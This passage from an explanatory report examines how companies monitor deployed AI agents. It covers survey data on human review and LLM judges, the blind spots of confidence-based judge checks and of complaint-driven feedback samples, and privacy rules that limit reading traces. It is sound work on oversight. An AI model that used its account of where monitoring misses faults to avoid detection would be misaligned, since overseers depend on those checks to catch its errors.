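Some employees use AI services through personal accounts, and those sessions leave no traces that their company can score, even if it records everything its own agents do. Incentives are another problem, since customers may not pay for monitoring, and a company that checks its own compliance has reasons to look for what is easy to find. One participant asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring when there are so many compliance failures.

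This is useful evidence of what people in the field find difficult. It doesn't establish how serious each obstacle is, because the number of statements on a topic depends on who attended and what they wanted to discuss. The workshops and the literature search had also ended by June 2025, before the six Claude faults and the incidents with OpenAI's agents.

### How much practitioners rely on people

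Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, asked people who build agents how they check their systems. They interviewed 20 teams and received 306 survey responses between April and November 2025. Their main survey analysis covers only 86 systems that were in production or pilot use.

The most quoted result is that 74% of these systems rely on human review. Respondents could choose more than one method, and 52% chose LLM judges and 42% chose rules. Every question was optional, and only 31 people answered this one, so the 74% represents 23 people. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 86%. This sample wasn't random, since many respondents came through conferences and the researchers' professional networks, and Pan and colleagues advise against treating the figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice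 is.

According to the paper's summary, 74% depend "primarily" on human evaluation, but the survey question does not support the word "primarily". Respondents listed the methods they used, so a team that spot-checked a few runs could have chosen human review alongside several automated methods. The interviews support the claim better, because all the interviewed teams that used LLM judges also had people review the output.

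Some of those teams had the judge rate its confidence in each response, then sent experts the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. The random sample is sensible because it is the team's only chance of finding faults that the judge passes with confidence. This resembles labelling flagged and passed refund runs separately, and a team that kept the counts could estimate its fault rate from them.

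"Human review" in this survey often means that a person approves an action the agent suggests, rather than reading traces afterwards. Of the 60 respondents who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said that their agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Just over half of the systems serve the company's own employees, who can often recognise a bad answer. The refund agent pays customers without anyone's approval, so it lacks the safeguard that most of these teams depend on. As companies give their agents more autonomy, the survey's 2025 findings will become a less reliable guide to how well people check the agents' work.

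The interviews also help explain why teams prefer people to automated tests. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test tasks with known correct outputs. In regulated fields, expert-made test sets took months of collecting and labelling. The team behind an agent that works on insurance approvals gets feedback only when something goes wrong later, such as a financial loss or a delay in a patient's approval. The team may have to wait months to learn whether a judge's verdict was right, but it may be tempted to rely on the verdict because it is available within minutes.

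Compliance wasn't most teams' main concern. Pan and colleagues asked which challenge was the greatest, and of the only 29 people who answered, 38% chose technical performance, including reliability, and 17% chose the category that covers compliance and user trust. Compliance may rank low because some teams have already dealt with it by restricting what their agents can do. Several interviewed teams, for example, had limited their agents to reading data or required approval at critical steps.

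Like the NIST workshops, the survey records what people do and find difficult, not how well their methods work. The three quarters of teams that use human review may do so because people catch more faults, because automated checks are hard to build, or because managers feel safer with a person involved. To find out which, researchers would need to have people and automated judges check the same runs, then compare both sets of verdicts with the correct ones.

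### Who may read the traces

Every method of checking whether a judge's verdicts are correct requires somebody to read real runs, and privacy rules can prevent that. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can read users' conversations with Claude, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. During the 2025 incident, these limits kept engineers from examining the conversations they needed to reproduce the faults.

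A user who sends feedback therefore supplies evidence as well as a complaint, but the conversations that get feedback aren't a representative sample. A participant in the NIST workshops warned that people tend to ignore automated requests for feedback unless they are unhappy. If a team tested its refund judge only on conversations that led to complaints, it would have many runs with faults that customers notice, but very few with faults they miss and very few ordinary runs without faults.

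The problem is common, because 69% of the deployed systems in Pan and colleagues' survey retrieve confidential or sensitive data. Some teams have contracts that forbid the model's supplier from training on their data, but these don't determine which of the company's own employees may read a customer's medical or financial details to check a verdict. Sharing traces between organisations is harder still. According to work on activity logs cited by Rao and colleagues, a company may be unable to share personal data legally without consent, and its promises to business customers may also forbid sharing.

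With an LLM judge, fewer people read traces, but someone still has to label runs to measure the judge's accuracy. Using a judge can also mean sending customers' data to another supplier. Leaving message content out of the traces protects privacy better, but Ghafouri's health-record experiments suggest it makes judges much less accurate.

Another option is to report only patterns across many conversations. Rao and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between privacy and detail, and cite Clio, a tool Anthropic uses to study how people use Claude, as an example. A summary might show that complaints about restocking fees had doubled without exposing any customer's messages. That could prompt an investigation, but investigators would still have to find the runs in which the agent had charged the wrong fee, because the summary wouldn't identify them.

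For rules that code can check, a company can keep most of the data where it is. A program inside the payment system could compare each refund with the authorised amount and send only the verdict and a case number to the dashboard. Someone with permission to see the customer's records would then need to open only the flagged cases and a small random sample of the others.
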